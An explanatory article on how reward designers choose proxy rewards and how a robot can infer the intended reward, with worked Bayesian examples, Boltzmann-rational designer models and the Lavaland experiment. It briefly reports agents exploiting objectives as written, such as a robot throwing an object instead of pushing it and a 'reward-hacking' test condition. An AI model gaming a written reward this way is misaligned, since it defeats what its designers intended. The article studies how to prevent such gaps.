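# Models of how designers choose proxy rewards

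## What does a model of the reward designer assume?

A designer model is an assumption about how people choose the reward functions they write for AI systems. A reward function scores what a system does. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, training pushes the system toward behavior that scores highly. The function a designer writes often leaves out or distorts part of what they want, but an engineer can still treat it as evidence of the designer's wishes. Inferring those wishes requires a designer model, and different models lead to different conclusions from the same function.

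Mismatches between the written goal and the intended one are common. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) concludes from a collection of cases that agents often satisfy the objective as written without doing what the researchers meant, and it recommends distrusting a new objective even after extensive experiments. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a humanoid robot that has to push a heavy object to a target. If the reward depends mainly on the object reaching the target, the robot may throw it instead of pushing it.

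### Rewards, policies and evidence

Researchers usually build a reward function from features and weights. Features are measurable properties of what the system does, such as the minutes a robot spends travelling or the number of times it crosses grass. Weights set how much each feature counts. The reward for a route is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. With a weight of −1 on minutes and −3 on grass crossings, a two-minute route that crosses grass once scores (−1 × 2) + (−3 × 1) = −5.

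A policy specifies what the system does in each situation it might meet. The best policy for a reward function is the one with the highest expected total reward, so it depends on the environment as well as the reward function. Two reward functions can therefore produce identical behavior in one environment and opposite behavior in another. This causes most of the difficulty in inferring a designer's intentions.

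The true reward is the reward function that expresses what the designer actually wants. Nobody observes it directly. Both *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) and *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describe the designer as knowing it implicitly, roughly as someone can tell good driving from bad without being able to list the weights. The proxy reward is the function the designer writes down. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gave the name "inverse reward design" to the task of inferring the true reward from the proxy and the setting in which the designer wrote it. The paper treats the written function as "merely" an observation about the intended one.

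The inference runs on Bayes' rule, which needs two inputs. The prior is how probable each candidate true reward is before anyone sees the proxy. The likelihood is the probability that a designer with a given true reward would write the proxy that the robot received. Multiplying the two for each candidate, then rescaling so that the results sum to one, gives the posterior, the probabilities of the candidates after seeing the proxy:

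P(true reward | proxy) = P(proxy | true reward) × P(true reward) / P(proxy)

The designer model supplies the likelihood of the proxy reward given the true reward. If that model is bad, a robot with an excellent prior can still end up confidently wrong, because it will misinterpret the proxy, its only direct evidence about the true reward.

### The reward design problem

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) formalized the designer's task while asking why evolution gave animals the rewards it did. Their framework has a learning agent, a space of reward functions it could have, a distribution of environments it might live in, and a fitness function that scores its whole history. The optimal reward function is the one in that space that yields the highest expected fitness across those environments. It need not resemble the fitness function, because a limited learner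 may achieve higher fitness with other signals.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues restated the problem for a human designer, with four parts:

- the true reward, r*, in the place of fitness
- an environment, M, in which the designer expects the robot to work
- a menu, R, of proxy rewards the designer could write
- an agent model, π, which gives the behavior to expect from the robot when it receives a particular reward in M

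The designer looks for the proxy r in R that maximizes the expected value of r*(ξ), where ξ is the robot's behavior drawn from π(ξ | r, M). This is the reward that produces what the designer wants when the robot acts on it in the expected environment. In the work of Singh and colleagues, the agent is limited and a computer searches for the best reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead put the limits in the designer, who solves the problem only approximately and makes mistakes.

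The inverse problem is to infer r* from the proxy, which also requires a set of candidate true rewards. *Active Inverse Reward Design* points out that this set need not match the menu, because people can want things they cannot write down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the inference cannot do well unless the prior gives some weight to the true reward or a decent approximation of it. This limitation applies to every method of this kind.

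Lee and colleagues give a recent version of the problem that leaves out the true reward. They define it with an instruction (in text or video, say), an environment, a space of reward functions, a learning algorithm and a score for how well the resulting behavior fits the instruction. This suits their purpose of having a language model write the reward code. It also moves the gap between what the author wants and what the author writes into the instruction, which raises the same question about the author.

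### Four things a designer model fixes

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of human feedback as choices from a set of options. For instance, a person who switches off a robot chose that over doing nothing, and the robot can learn from the comparison between stopping and carrying on. Their framework has a set of options, a mapping from each option to robot behavior, and a rule that makes better options more likely to be chosen. When a person writes a reward, the options are a menu of possible rewards and the mapping is the agent model, which also needs an environment to turn a reward into behavior. A model of the reward designer therefore makes four assumptions, about the menu, the agent model, the environment and the choice rule.

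- The menu: which rewards could the designer have written? A missing penalty is informative only if the designer had some way to include it. Jeon and colleagues note that when nobody observes the set of options, the robot may get it wrong and draw worse inferences.
- The anticipated situations are the environments the designer had in mind or tested when writing the proxy. Researchers usually call them training environments. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* the designer writes a separate proxy for each one, so the robot knows exactly which setting each proxy was for.
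- The agent model is the designer's belief about how the robot will behave when it receives a reward. A designer who expects flawless planning has reason to write something different from one who expects a clumsy learner.
- The rule of choice covers how the designer gets from the menu to a single proxy, and how reliably. The commonest rule makes a proxy exponentially more probable the better the behavior it produces.

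A model can fix one of these by making it irrelevant. The simplest designer model does this with the anticipated situations and the agent model, and a small example shows the drawback.

### A robot, two maps and three rewards

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate their idea with an engineer, Alice, who expects her robot to encounter grass lawns and dirt paths. She writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass where possible. The robot then encounters lava, which she never considered, and drives into it. The example here simplifies that story so that every number fits on one line.

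A robot has to pick a route. On the training map, the one the designer had in front of her, it can take a grass shortcut (2 minutes, one grass crossing) or a dirt road (4 minutes). On a new map, which the robot meets later, it can take a lava shortcut (2 minutes, one lava crossing) or a detour (5 minutes). There are three reward functions:

- S (speed) gives −1 per minute.
- SG (speed and grass) gives the same, and −3 per grass crossing.
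- SGL (speed, grass and lava) gives the same as SG, and −10 per lava crossing.

These three rewards are both the proxies the designer can choose from and the candidates for her true reward. A star marks a true reward, so SGL* means that the designer wants the robot to save time, avoid grass and avoid lava, whichever proxy she wrote. Each route scores as follows.

| Reward | Grass shortcut | Dirt road | Choice on training map | Lava shortcut | Detour | Choice on new map |
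|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | −2 | −4 | grass | −2 | −5 | lava |
| SG | −5 | −4 | dirt | −2 | −5 | lava |
| SGL | −5 | −4 | dirt | −12 | −5 | detour |

SG and SGL produce the same route on the training map and different routes on the new one. S*, SG* and SGL* each have a prior probability of one third. The designer writes SG.

Suppose that when the robot reaches the lava, it picks the route with the highest expected true reward under its posterior. If p is the probability of SGL*, the lava shortcut is worth −2 − 10p on average, and the detour is worth −5 whatever the true reward, so the detour is better when p exceeds 30%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more cautious planner that judges each route by the worst of a sample of rewards drawn from the posterior. That planner would avoid the lava whenever SGL* appeared in the sample, even if its probability was low, which would make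 it harder to see the differences between designer models that the example is meant to show.

Before the robot sees any proxy, p is one third and the lava shortcut is worth about −5.3. This is slightly less than the detour is worth, so the robot would take the detour.

### The designer as a copyist

The simplest model assumes that the designer tries to write down her true reward but occasionally makes a mistake. If she writes the true reward 90% of the time and each of the other two rewards 5% of the time, the likelihood of seeing SG is 5% under S*, 90% under SG* and 5% under SGL*. With a uniform prior, the posterior probabilities equal these likelihoods.

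| True reward | Prior | Likelihood of SG | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| S* | 33.3% | 5% | 5% |
| SG* | 33.3% | 90% | 90% |
| SGL* | 33.3% | 5% | 5% |

At 5%, SGL* is far below the 30% threshold. The lava shortcut is now worth −2.5 on average, against −5 for the detour, so the robot drives over the lava. In effect, it treats the penalty for crossing lava as half a point (5% of the full 10), while the shortcut saves three points. Reading the proxy has made the robot confident about crossing lava, where it was hesitant before, even though that choice never came up on the training map.

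The same result holds at accuracies well below 90%. If the designer copies correctly with probability a and splits the rest evenly, the posterior on SGL* is (1 − a)/2, which exceeds 30% only when a is below 40%. A designer picking from the menu at random would be right 33% of the time. So the robot avoids the lava only if it thinks she is barely better than random, and then it learns little from her about grass either. Setting a to 100% gives the literal reading, in which the proxy is the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a robot that plans this way as the baseline in their experiments.

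More refined accounts of copying errors do not help much. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) considers two of them in its work on merging conflicting reward functions. In the first, each weight has an independent chance of being corrupted. SG differs from S in one weight and from SGL in one weight, so if errors in the grass and lava weights are equally probable, S* and SGL* remain equally probable. The second adds Gaussian noise to the true weights, so that small errors are common and large ones rare. This gives a worse result, because getting from SGL* to SG takes an error of 10 in the lava weight, while getting from S* to SG takes an error of only 3 in the grass weight. With a standard deviation of 3, the posterior is about 38% S*, 62% SG* and 0.2% SGL*. If SGL* penalized lava more heavily, the model would give an even lower probability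 that the designer minded lava.

All of these accounts measure the distance between two lists of weights, and none of them uses the map. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) states this as a formal assumption: once the true reward is fixed, the proxy is statistically independent of the environment. The paper uses the assumption to work out how much information a safe proxy would have to carry, not to interpret a particular designer, and it may be harmless for that purpose. But a designer model that makes this assumption treats leaving out lava the same way whether there was no lava in the environment or the designer was looking straight at it.

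Sometimes that is the right way to read an omission. If a designer worked down a checklist of terrains, reached lava and gave it no penalty, that choice is evidence about lava, and SGL* could be true only if the designer had made something like a slip of the pen. The copying model also takes little computation, because the robot need not work out what each reward on the menu would have made it do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify that planning problem as the bottleneck in their own method.

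But the designer in the example had only the training map, not a checklist. If she had wanted SGL and written SG, she would have seen the robot take the dirt road, as she wished, and no number of further trials on that map would have exposed the missing penalty. If she had wanted only speed, the same proxy would have visibly added two minutes to every trip. The copying model assigns both mistakes the same 5% probability, and under it, SG is evidence for SG* over SGL* at odds of 18 to 1.

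## What follows if the designer is a noisy optimizer?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a designer who considers how the robot would behave on the training map under each reward, and who tends to pick one that makes it behave as she wants. A proxy is more probable the better the resulting behavior scores on her true reward, regardless of whether its weights resemble the true weights. If the map has no lava, a designer who wants the robot to avoid lava can leave it out of the proxy without lowering her true reward, so the omission is not a mistake under this model. Under the copying model, the same omission was a slip with a 5% probability.

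### The choice rule

Let V(r) be the true value of a proxy r, meaning the expected true reward of the behavior that r produces in the training environment M. The model is then

P(r | r*, M) = exp(β × V(r)) / Σ exp(β × V(r′))

where the sum runs over every proxy r′ on the menu. *Active Inverse Reward Design* and *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* both adopted this rule.

For the agent model, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer expects an approximately optimal robot, which favors better routes but doesn't always take the best one. To keep the numbers simple, the robot in the running example always takes the best route.

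The exponential turns differences in value into ratios of probability. With β = 1, a proxy is about 2.7 times as probable as another if its behavior is worth one point more, and about 7.4 times as probable if its behavior is worth two points more. Researchers call this kind of choice Boltzmann-rational and β the rationality parameter. The size of β depends on the units of the reward. If the penalty for time were one point per second instead of one point per minute, and every other penalty also grew by a factor of 60, the same designer would have a β of 1/60.

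The denominator makes the probabilities of all the proxies sum to one. It also measures how well the designer could have done with the other proxies on the menu, and in the running example all the evidence comes from the denominator.

### Reading SG with β = 1

On the training map, S sends the robot over the grass, and both SG and SGL send it down the dirt road. The sum therefore has three terms, one for the grass shortcut and two for the dirt road.

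| True reward | Value of grass shortcut | Value of dirt road | Sum over the menu | Likelihood of SG | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S* | −2 | −4 | 0.135 + 0.018 + 0.018 = 0.172 | 0.107 | 11% |
| SG* | −5 | −4 | 0.007 + 0.018 + 0.018 = 0.043 | 0.422 | 44% |
| SGL* | −5 | −4 | 0.007 + 0.018 + 0.018 = 0.043 | 0.422 | 44% |

The dirt road is worth −4 under all three true rewards, so the numerator is always 0.018 and the likelihoods differ only because the sums in the denominator do. SG is a surprising choice for a designer who cared only about speed, because she could have got −2 by writing S. If she also minded grass, no available proxy was better than SG.

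Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with the way people interpret speech. A listener who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that some are not. The sentence does not strictly imply this, but a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. In the same way, SG is evidence about grass because the designer could have chosen S instead.

With the probability of SGL* at 44%, the lava shortcut is worth −6.4 on average, compared with −5 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. The odds of SG* over SGL* are even under the new model, compared with 18 to 1 under the copying model.

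SG* and SGL* stay equally likely because they agree about everything that could happen on the training map. Each menu item has the same value under both, so the designer's choice cannot distinguish them, and their relative odds stay what they were in the prior. The robot therefore avoids concluding from a lava-free map that lava is harmless, but it does not learn that lava is bad. Suppose the prior had been 45% for S*, 45% for SG* and 10% for SGL*. The posterior on SGL* would be 15%, below the 30% at which the detour becomes the better choice, and a robot maximizing expected reward would drive over the lava.

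The same reasoning applies to what the designer writes. SGL also produces the dirt road, so a robot that received SGL would end up with exactly the posterior it gets from SG. This is a real drawback, because if a designer added a penalty for lava in case the robot ever met any, the penalty would have no effect on the robot's beliefs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues openly accept that rewards that lead to similar behavior in the training environment should count as equally likely, whichever of them the designer wrote.

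The robot can still learn about lava indirectly, through the prior. If the designer had written S, the posterior would be 72% S*, 14% SG* and 14% SGL*, and the robot would take the lava shortcut. Nothing on the training map bears on lava in this case either, but the only candidate that penalizes lava also penalizes grass, so evidence that she does not mind grass also makes it less likely that she minds lava. Adding a separate "speed and lava" reward to the candidates would weaken that link.

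### From random choice to perfect choice

Changing β changes how much the robot reads into the choice of SG over S.

| β | Likelihood of SG under S* | Likelihood of SG under SG* or SGL* | Posterior on S*, SG*, SGL* | Average value of lava shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 33%, 33%, 33% | −5.3 |
| 1 | 0.107 | 0.422 | 11%, 44%, 44% | −6.4 |
| 5 | 0.00005 | 0.498 | 0.005%, 50%, 50% | −7.0 |
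| infinite | 0 | 0.5 | 0%, 50%, 50% | −7.0 |

At β = 0 the designer picks from the menu at random, and the posterior equals the prior. At β = 5 the robot has practically ruled out S*. With equal priors, the probability of SGL* never falls below one third at these settings, so the robot takes the detour however much it trusts the designer. Under the copying model, by contrast, trusting her more made the robot more willing to cross lava.

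Jeon and colleagues describe what happens at the limit of perfect choice. A designer with infinite β only ever writes a proxy that does at least as well as every alternative, so the robot can treat the proxy as a list of inequalities:

V(SG) ≥ V(r′) for every r′ on the menu

S* fails this test, because −4 is less than −2. SG* and SGL* pass, because −4 is more than −5.

The inequalities also show that the exact number in a proxy may reveal little about the true reward. Suppose the true reward gives −1 per minute and −g per grass crossing, with g unknown. The dirt road then scores −4 and the grass shortcut −2 − g, so the dirt road is at least as good whenever g is 2 or more. The designer wrote a penalty of 3, but any g of 2 or more fits her choice equally well, so the robot can conclude only that she would give up two minutes to avoid a grass crossing. On a later map where the grass saves ten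 minutes, the robot has no firm evidence about which route she would want.

### A costly sum, and a shortcut through demonstrations

The sum over the menu is easy to compute with three proxies and two routes. In general, each term requires solving a planning problem to find the behavior that some proxy r′ would produce. Five features with ten possible weights each make a menu of 100,000 proxies, which means solving 100,000 planning problems. Continuous weights turn the sum into an integral. The sum also depends on the candidate true reward, so it does not cancel when the robot applies Bayes' rule. Statisticians call this kind of likelihood doubly intractable, because it contains one normalizing constant that nobody can compute within another.

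Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two ways around this. One is to sample a limited number of proxies from the menu and add up only those. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), points out that the robot can solve the planning problem for each sampled proxy once and reuse the result. For each candidate true reward, the robot then has to solve one more planning problem, to find the best behavior for that candidate. The team found that adding this behavior to the sum helped. The thesis suggests that this is because the largest term in a sum of exponentials is often a fair approximation to the whole sum, and the candidate's own best behavior supplies the largest term.

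The other way is to sum over everything the robot could do in the training environment instead of everything the designer could write:

P(r* | r) ∝ [exp(V(r)) / Σ exp(r*(ξ))]^β × P(r*)

Here ξ runs over the possible trajectories, which in the example are the two routes. The fraction in brackets is the probability that a somewhat noisy demonstrator with true reward r* would show the robot this behavior. It comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from demonstrations of the behavior they want. Raising the fraction to the power β has the same effect as watching the demonstration β times, so more trust in the designer counts as more demonstrations. So the robot computes what the proxy would make it do on the training map, treats that behavior as β demonstrations by the designer, and runs an existing inverse reinforcement learning algorithm.

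In the example with β = 1, the robot updates as if it had watched one trip down the dirt road. That demonstration has probability 0.119 under S* and 0.731 under either SG* or SGL*. The posterior probabilities of S*, SG* and SGL* are 8%, 46% and 46%, close to the exact model's 11%, 44% and 44%. The results differ only because the menu has two proxies that lead to the dirt road, while the list of routes includes the road once.

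The two versions can differ more when β is large. Suppose another candidate true reward has a grass penalty of 30 instead of 3. In the exact model with β = 5, SG is almost equally probable under either penalty, because SG is the designer's best choice in both cases. Five pretend demonstrations favor the penalty of 30 by nearly five to one, because a noisy demonstrator who hated grass that much would be far less likely to cross it by mistake. But if the designer expects the robot to stray onto the grass now and then, as in the paper's own agent model, some of the pretend demonstrations cross the grass too, and the inference moves back toward the penalty she wrote.

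According to the thesis, writing a proxy is useful even if it amounts to a set of demonstrations. A designer can use a proxy to specify a complicated behavior without performing it or controlling the robot directly, because the planner works out the details.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that, in both versions, adding the same amounts to the feature counts of every trajectory in the training environment leaves the posterior unchanged. The shift does not change which behavior is best for any proxy, so the robot behaves as before. For a given true reward, every value V changes by the same amount, c. The numerator and every term of the sum in the denominator therefore gain the same factor, exp(βc), which cancels.

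Suppose both routes on the training map had to cross one strip of lava at the start. Under SGL*, the dirt road would be worth −14 instead of −4. No proxy could have avoided the strip, so crossing it is no evidence about whether the designer minds lava. The sum over the menu corrects for this, and SG* and SGL* remain equally probable. A robot that used only the numerator would instead conclude, at odds of about 22,000 to 1, that she did not mind lava, because her proxy led to a route that SGL* penalizes heavily.

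### Where the exponential comes from

Many other rules would also make better proxies more probable, so the exponential needs a justification. Jeon and colleagues derive it from satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling for an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Their satisficing designer gets, on average, a true value some amount ε below the maximum. Many probability distributions over the menu have that average. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the most spread-out of them, because any other choice would build in information that nobody has supplied.

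Finding it is a short exercise in calculus. Maximize the entropy −Σ p(r) log p(r), subject to two conditions: the probabilities sum to one, and the average of V(r) equals the maximum minus ε. With a multiplier λ for the first condition and β for the second, setting the derivative to zero gives

−log p(r) − 1 + λ + β × V(r) = 0

so p(r) is proportional to exp(β × V(r)). The rationality parameter is the multiplier on the average value, and each ε has exactly one β. As ε shrinks to zero, β goes to infinity. When ε equals the average loss from picking at random, β is zero, and a still larger ε makes β negative, which describes someone who tends to choose badly.

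This justifies the exponential as a cautious guess when the robot's only information about the designer is her average loss, but it doesn't show that people choose this way.

The derivation of the Boltzmann designer limits her average loss but sets no minimum for any single choice. Simon's satisficer takes the first option above a threshold, even if a better one exists. The Boltzmann designer has no threshold, so she sometimes accepts a terrible proxy, though she still favors the best of several good ones. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* presents the two ideas as equivalent, while *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a critique of the field's reliance on preferences and rational choice, lists satisficing among the human habits that noisy rationality fails to capture. The disagreement depends on what satisficing means. The derivation holds if satisficing means a certain average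 shortfall, but not if it means a way of searching through options, because the derivation doesn't model search.

Another gap is that each true reward has its own derivation, with its own maximum and its own ε, but the designer model uses a single β for all of them. In the example, β = 1 gives an average loss of 0.43 points if the true reward is S* and 0.16 points if it is SG*. Keeping the average loss at 0.43 in both cases would require a β of about −0.4 under SG*, because even a random choice would lose only 0.33 points there. Assuming that the designer is equally rational whatever she wants is therefore different from assuming that she is equally tolerant of loss, and the maximum-entropy argument gives no reason to prefer either assumption.

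The exponential form can also be justified by consistency. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) shows that with three or more options, two requirements are enough to produce it. Better options must be more probable, and the ratio between the probabilities of two options must depend only on the difference in their values, whatever else is available. The ratio of A's probability to B's, times the ratio of B's to C's, must equal the ratio of A's to C's, and an exponential is the only increasing function that satisfies this for all values. Pitis offers these requirements as advice for building artificial agents and does not claim that people follow them. He also warns that the second requirement fails when some options are redundant, as SG and SGL are on the training map.

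Neither argument is evidence about people who write reward functions, so whether the rule describes them is still an empirical question. The rule is practical because one number covers everything from guessing to perfection.

### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method in Lavaland, a simulated version of the story about Alice and the lava. The robot moves in four directions on a grid of dirt, grass, lava and target squares. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers compared a robot that took the proxy literally with robots that used either of the two approximations above, measuring the fraction of runs in which each robot entered a lava square.

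There were four conditions. In two of them, the robot had sensors that reported the type of terrain directly:

- In the side-effects condition, lava had its own indicator, which was never active in training. The proxy's weight on lava therefore had no influence on the training behavior.
- In the reward-hacking condition, two sensors agreed about every square in training but disagreed about lava, which looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. A reward that relied on either sensor would have produced the same training behavior.

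In the other two conditions, which were harder, the robot received 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain, and had no indicator for lava. The intended proxy gave +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one condition, the researchers fitted a linear reward to the raw numbers, using 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. In the other, a classifier first labeled each square as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy scored the labels.

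The robots that inferred the true reward entered lava less often than the literal robot in both easy conditions. The results with raw observations were similar, even though neither the designer nor the robot had any concept of lava. All the methods did much worse with the classifier, which labeled some lava squares as target. These errors misled the literal robot, and the robots that made inferences had to reason about mislabeled terrain.

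Part of this success comes from cautious planning. Suppose the running example had a fourth candidate, a true reward that gives +10 for each lava crossing. Nothing on the training map would count against it, so it would be exactly as probable as SGL*. The lava rewards of the two would cancel on average, so a robot maximizing expected reward would take the lava shortcut. This is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues needed their worst-case planner. They acknowledge that a robot using it also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold.

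Planning for the worst case requires comparing the sampled rewards, but the posterior ignores constant shifts, so it does not fix how high or low each reward is overall. The comparison therefore needs a common reference point. The team tried three reference points, each with two ways of taking the worst case, and kept the combination that worked best. In that combination, the robot took the worst reward separately at each step of its route and measured every reward against the average features of its training behavior. The team chose it using the side-effects and reward-hacking setups, the same two that appear in the main results, so those results show the method with a planner already tuned to the task.

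The comparison with a literal robot also doesn't show how much the designer model contributed, because no condition paired the cautious planner with a different designer model. In the running example, the copying model leaves SGL* at 5%, and a sample of 50 rewards would still include it 92% of the time. A cautious robot would then avoid the lava under either model. Lavaland shows that uncertainty of roughly the right shape, combined with caution, prevents a certain kind of accident, but counting lava entries cannot show whether that uncertainty came from the right account of the designer.

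The researchers drew the proxies uniformly at random in the easy conditions and fixed the values themselves in the hard ones, so no proxy came from a person acting as the designer. A designer who picked uniformly from the menu would have a β of zero, and her choice would carry no information. The experiment therefore tests the inference and takes the designer model as given. In the published reviews from NIPS (2017), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer called the environments toy problems and wanted to see the method in a real-world setting with a reward obtained from a human. Hadfield-Menell describes later studies in which people wrote the rewards. Those studies compared ways of asking for a reward, and the participants worked toward a behavior that the researchers had shown them.

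### Independent and unbiased errors

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list their error model's simplicity as a limitation. They say it implicitly assumes independent, identically distributed errors, and they leave systematic biases and studies with human subjects to future work. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) makes the same point about training AI systems on human preferences, where a fixed β treats every departure from the person's true reward as uniform random noise. A designer modeled this way is as likely to pick one proxy as another that does equally well, so she has no systematic bias toward a particular kind of mistake.

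*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that Boltzmann rationality does not model learning or exploration. It describes someone whose choices are suboptimal to a constant degree, so a designer is as error-prone on her fiftieth attempt as on her first unless somebody raises β by hand.

The independence assumption matters most when the robot has several proxies from the same person. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* treats each proxy as depending only on the true reward and the environment it was written for, so the robot can multiply the proxies' likelihoods. Suppose a designer who wants only speed habitually penalizes grass, perhaps because her previous robot got stuck in it. She writes SG for the training map and for two similar maps. With β = 1, the odds of SG* over S* are about 4 to 1 after one proxy and about 62 to 1 after three, even though the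 second and third proxies come from the same habit as the first.

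## Which situations did the designer have in mind?

The calculations so far assumed that the robot knew which map the designer had worked from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the robot knows the designer's training environment, and that only the place where it later works is new. But a written reward doesn't record which situations its designer was thinking about, and a robot that guesses them wrongly can conclude that the designer allowed something they had simply not considered.

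### If the designer had seen the lava

Suppose the designer had both maps in front of her and wanted one reward that would work on both. The value of a proxy is now the total true reward of the two routes it produces. S leads to the grass shortcut and the lava shortcut, SG to the dirt road and the lava shortcut, and SGL to the dirt road and the detour. With β = 1 and equal priors, a robot that receives SG gets these results:

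| True reward | Total value of S | Total value of SG | Total value of SGL | Likelihood of SG | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S* | −4 | −6 | −9 | 0.118 | 14% |
| SG* | −7 | −6 | −9 | 0.705 | 86% |
| SGL* | −17 | −16 | −9 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

If the designer's true reward were SGL*, she would lose seven points by writing SG instead of SGL, because she would see the robot drive over the lava. She would therefore be about 1,100 times as likely to write SGL as SG. Since she wrote SG, the robot can almost rule out SGL*, and it takes the lava shortcut, which is now worth about −2 on average.

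In the previous section, the robot had the same proxy, prior and β, and took the detour. The only difference is what the designer had seen. The odds of SG* over SGL* were even when she had seen only the training map, and they are now about 775 to 1. The copying model puts them at 18 to 1 in both cases, which is far too high if she never saw the lava and too low if she did.

Under the noisy-optimizer model, leaving out a term is evidence only if the term would have changed what the robot did in a situation the designer considered. If lava sat in a corner of her map, away from every sensible route, S, SG and SGL would produce the same behavior with the lava there as without it. Leaving out the penalty would still not make the robot perform worse, so the omission would not be evidence. This is stricter than common sense, since most people would think it meant something if an engineer could see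 lava on the screen and gave it no penalty.

People interpret each other's omissions in a similar way. Inferring "some of the apples are not red" from "some of the apples are red" is only reasonable if the speaker has looked at all the apples. Goodman and Stuhlmüller tested this with 50 participants in *Knowledge and Implicature* (2013). In one story, Laura receives three letters of a kind that almost always contain checks. She says how many she has opened and that some of the letters have checks inside. Participants divided $100 among the possible numbers of checks. When Laura had opened all three letters, they bet less on three checks than on two. When she had opened only one or two, this difference disappeared.

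Zhang, Bergen and colleagues (2023), in *Scalar Implicature is Sensitive to Contextual Alternatives*, found the effect again in four preregistered experiments. When the context contained no number words, participants gave "not all" an average probability of 61–65% if the speaker had checked everything and 40–45% if she had not. The experiments show that listeners adjust for what a speaker has seen, which is the adjustment the robot has to make, but they don't show how people write rewards.

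### When the robot does not know what she foresaw

A robot that is unsure about the anticipated situations can average over the possibilities. If A stands for one possible set of situations, then

P(r | r*) = Σ P(A) × P(r | r*, A)

where the sum runs over every set the robot considers. The method of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is the special case in which one set has all the probability. Suppose instead that the robot gives even odds to "training map only" and "both maps".

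| What the robot believes she had in mind | Proxy | S* | SG* | SGL* | Choice at the lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training map only | SG or SGL | 11% | 44% | 44% | detour |
| Both maps | SG | 14% | 86% | 0.1% | lava |
| Both maps | SGL | 0.6% | 3% | 96% | detour |
| Even odds | SG | 13% | 63% | 24% | lava |
| Even odds | SGL | 6% | 23% | 71% | detour |

If the robot starts with even odds on whether the designer had considered lava, the probability of SGL* given SG is 24%, which is below the 30% threshold, so the robot drives over the lava. It would take the detour only if it had started out at least 64% sure that the designer was thinking of the training map alone. A moderate suspicion that she had considered lava would therefore remove the protection that the noisy-optimizer model seemed to offer. A robot that planned for the worst case would still be safe here.

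In the basic model, an explicit penalty for lava had no effect on the robot's beliefs. The table shows that this drawback also disappears once the robot allows that the designer may have considered the new map too. If she considered only the training map, SG and SGL are still tied. If she considered both, she would almost always write SGL when she minded lava and rarely when she didn't. Averaging over the two cases preserves this difference, so the proxy SGL raises the probability of SGL* to 71%, compared with 24% for the proxy SG.

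The choice of proxy barely changes the robot's estimate of which maps the designer had in mind. After SGL, the probability that she considered both maps rises from 50% to 52%. That increase seems too small, since a lava penalty is an obvious sign that she thought about lava. It is small because the model assumes that a designer who had only the training map in mind is as likely to include a lava penalty, which is useless there, as to leave it out. Real designers have some reason to keep a reward short. If she loses one point for each penalty she writes, SGL raises the probability that she considered both maps to 75%, and the probability of SGL* to 86%.

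Linguists have studied the same kind of inference. *Wonky worlds* studies how people interpret sentences such as "Some of the marbles sank", which is odd because marbles normally all sink. A leading model of interpretation greatly overestimated how much general knowledge would influence listeners. Its predictions became much better once it allowed for listeners being uncertain about what background knowledge the speaker was using. A penalty that seems pointless gives the robot a similar reason to reconsider what the designer was assuming about the world.

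The averaging formula also assumes that what the designer foresees is independent of what she wants, which is doubtful because people tend to think about the things they care about. Suppose that a designer who minds lava thinks of the new map nine times out of ten, and a designer who doesn't mind it thinks of it one time in ten. After SG, the probability of SGL* drops from 24% to 7%, even though the overall chance that she thought of lava is lower than before. If she minded lava, she would probably have remembered it, so her silence is stronger evidence that she doesn't mind it. For hazards that nobody in her position would think of, silence is still only weak evidence.

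### One reward for all the maps, or one for each

Designers usually test on several environments and look for a reward that works in all of them. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* calls this joint design. With environments M₁ to M_N, and Vᵢ(r) for the true value of the behavior that r produces in Mᵢ, the likelihood is

P(r | r*, M₁, …, M_N) = exp(β × Σ Vᵢ(r)) / Σ exp(β × Σ Vᵢ(r′))

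The inner sums run over the environments, and the outer sum in the denominator runs over the menu. He and Dragan (2021) use the same rule in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the likelihood is proportional to the product of the likelihoods for the separate environments. The "both maps" rows above come from this formula.

Adding up the values makes a designer who tests on five copies of the training map count as five times as rational, because every difference in value is five times as large. With hundreds of test maps, the model makes her almost infallible about everything the maps cover. In practice, though, a larger test set can make the task harder, because a change that fixes the robot's behavior on one map often breaks it on another. *Simplifying Reward Design* proposes an alternative for this reason. A robot could divide the sum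 by the number of environments, which would keep β constant, but then extra tests would add no confidence.

Their alternative is independent design, in which the designer writes a separate proxy for each environment and need not make them agree. The robot multiplies the likelihoods:

P(r* | r₁, …, r_N) ∝ P(r*) × Π P(rᵢ | r*, Mᵢ)

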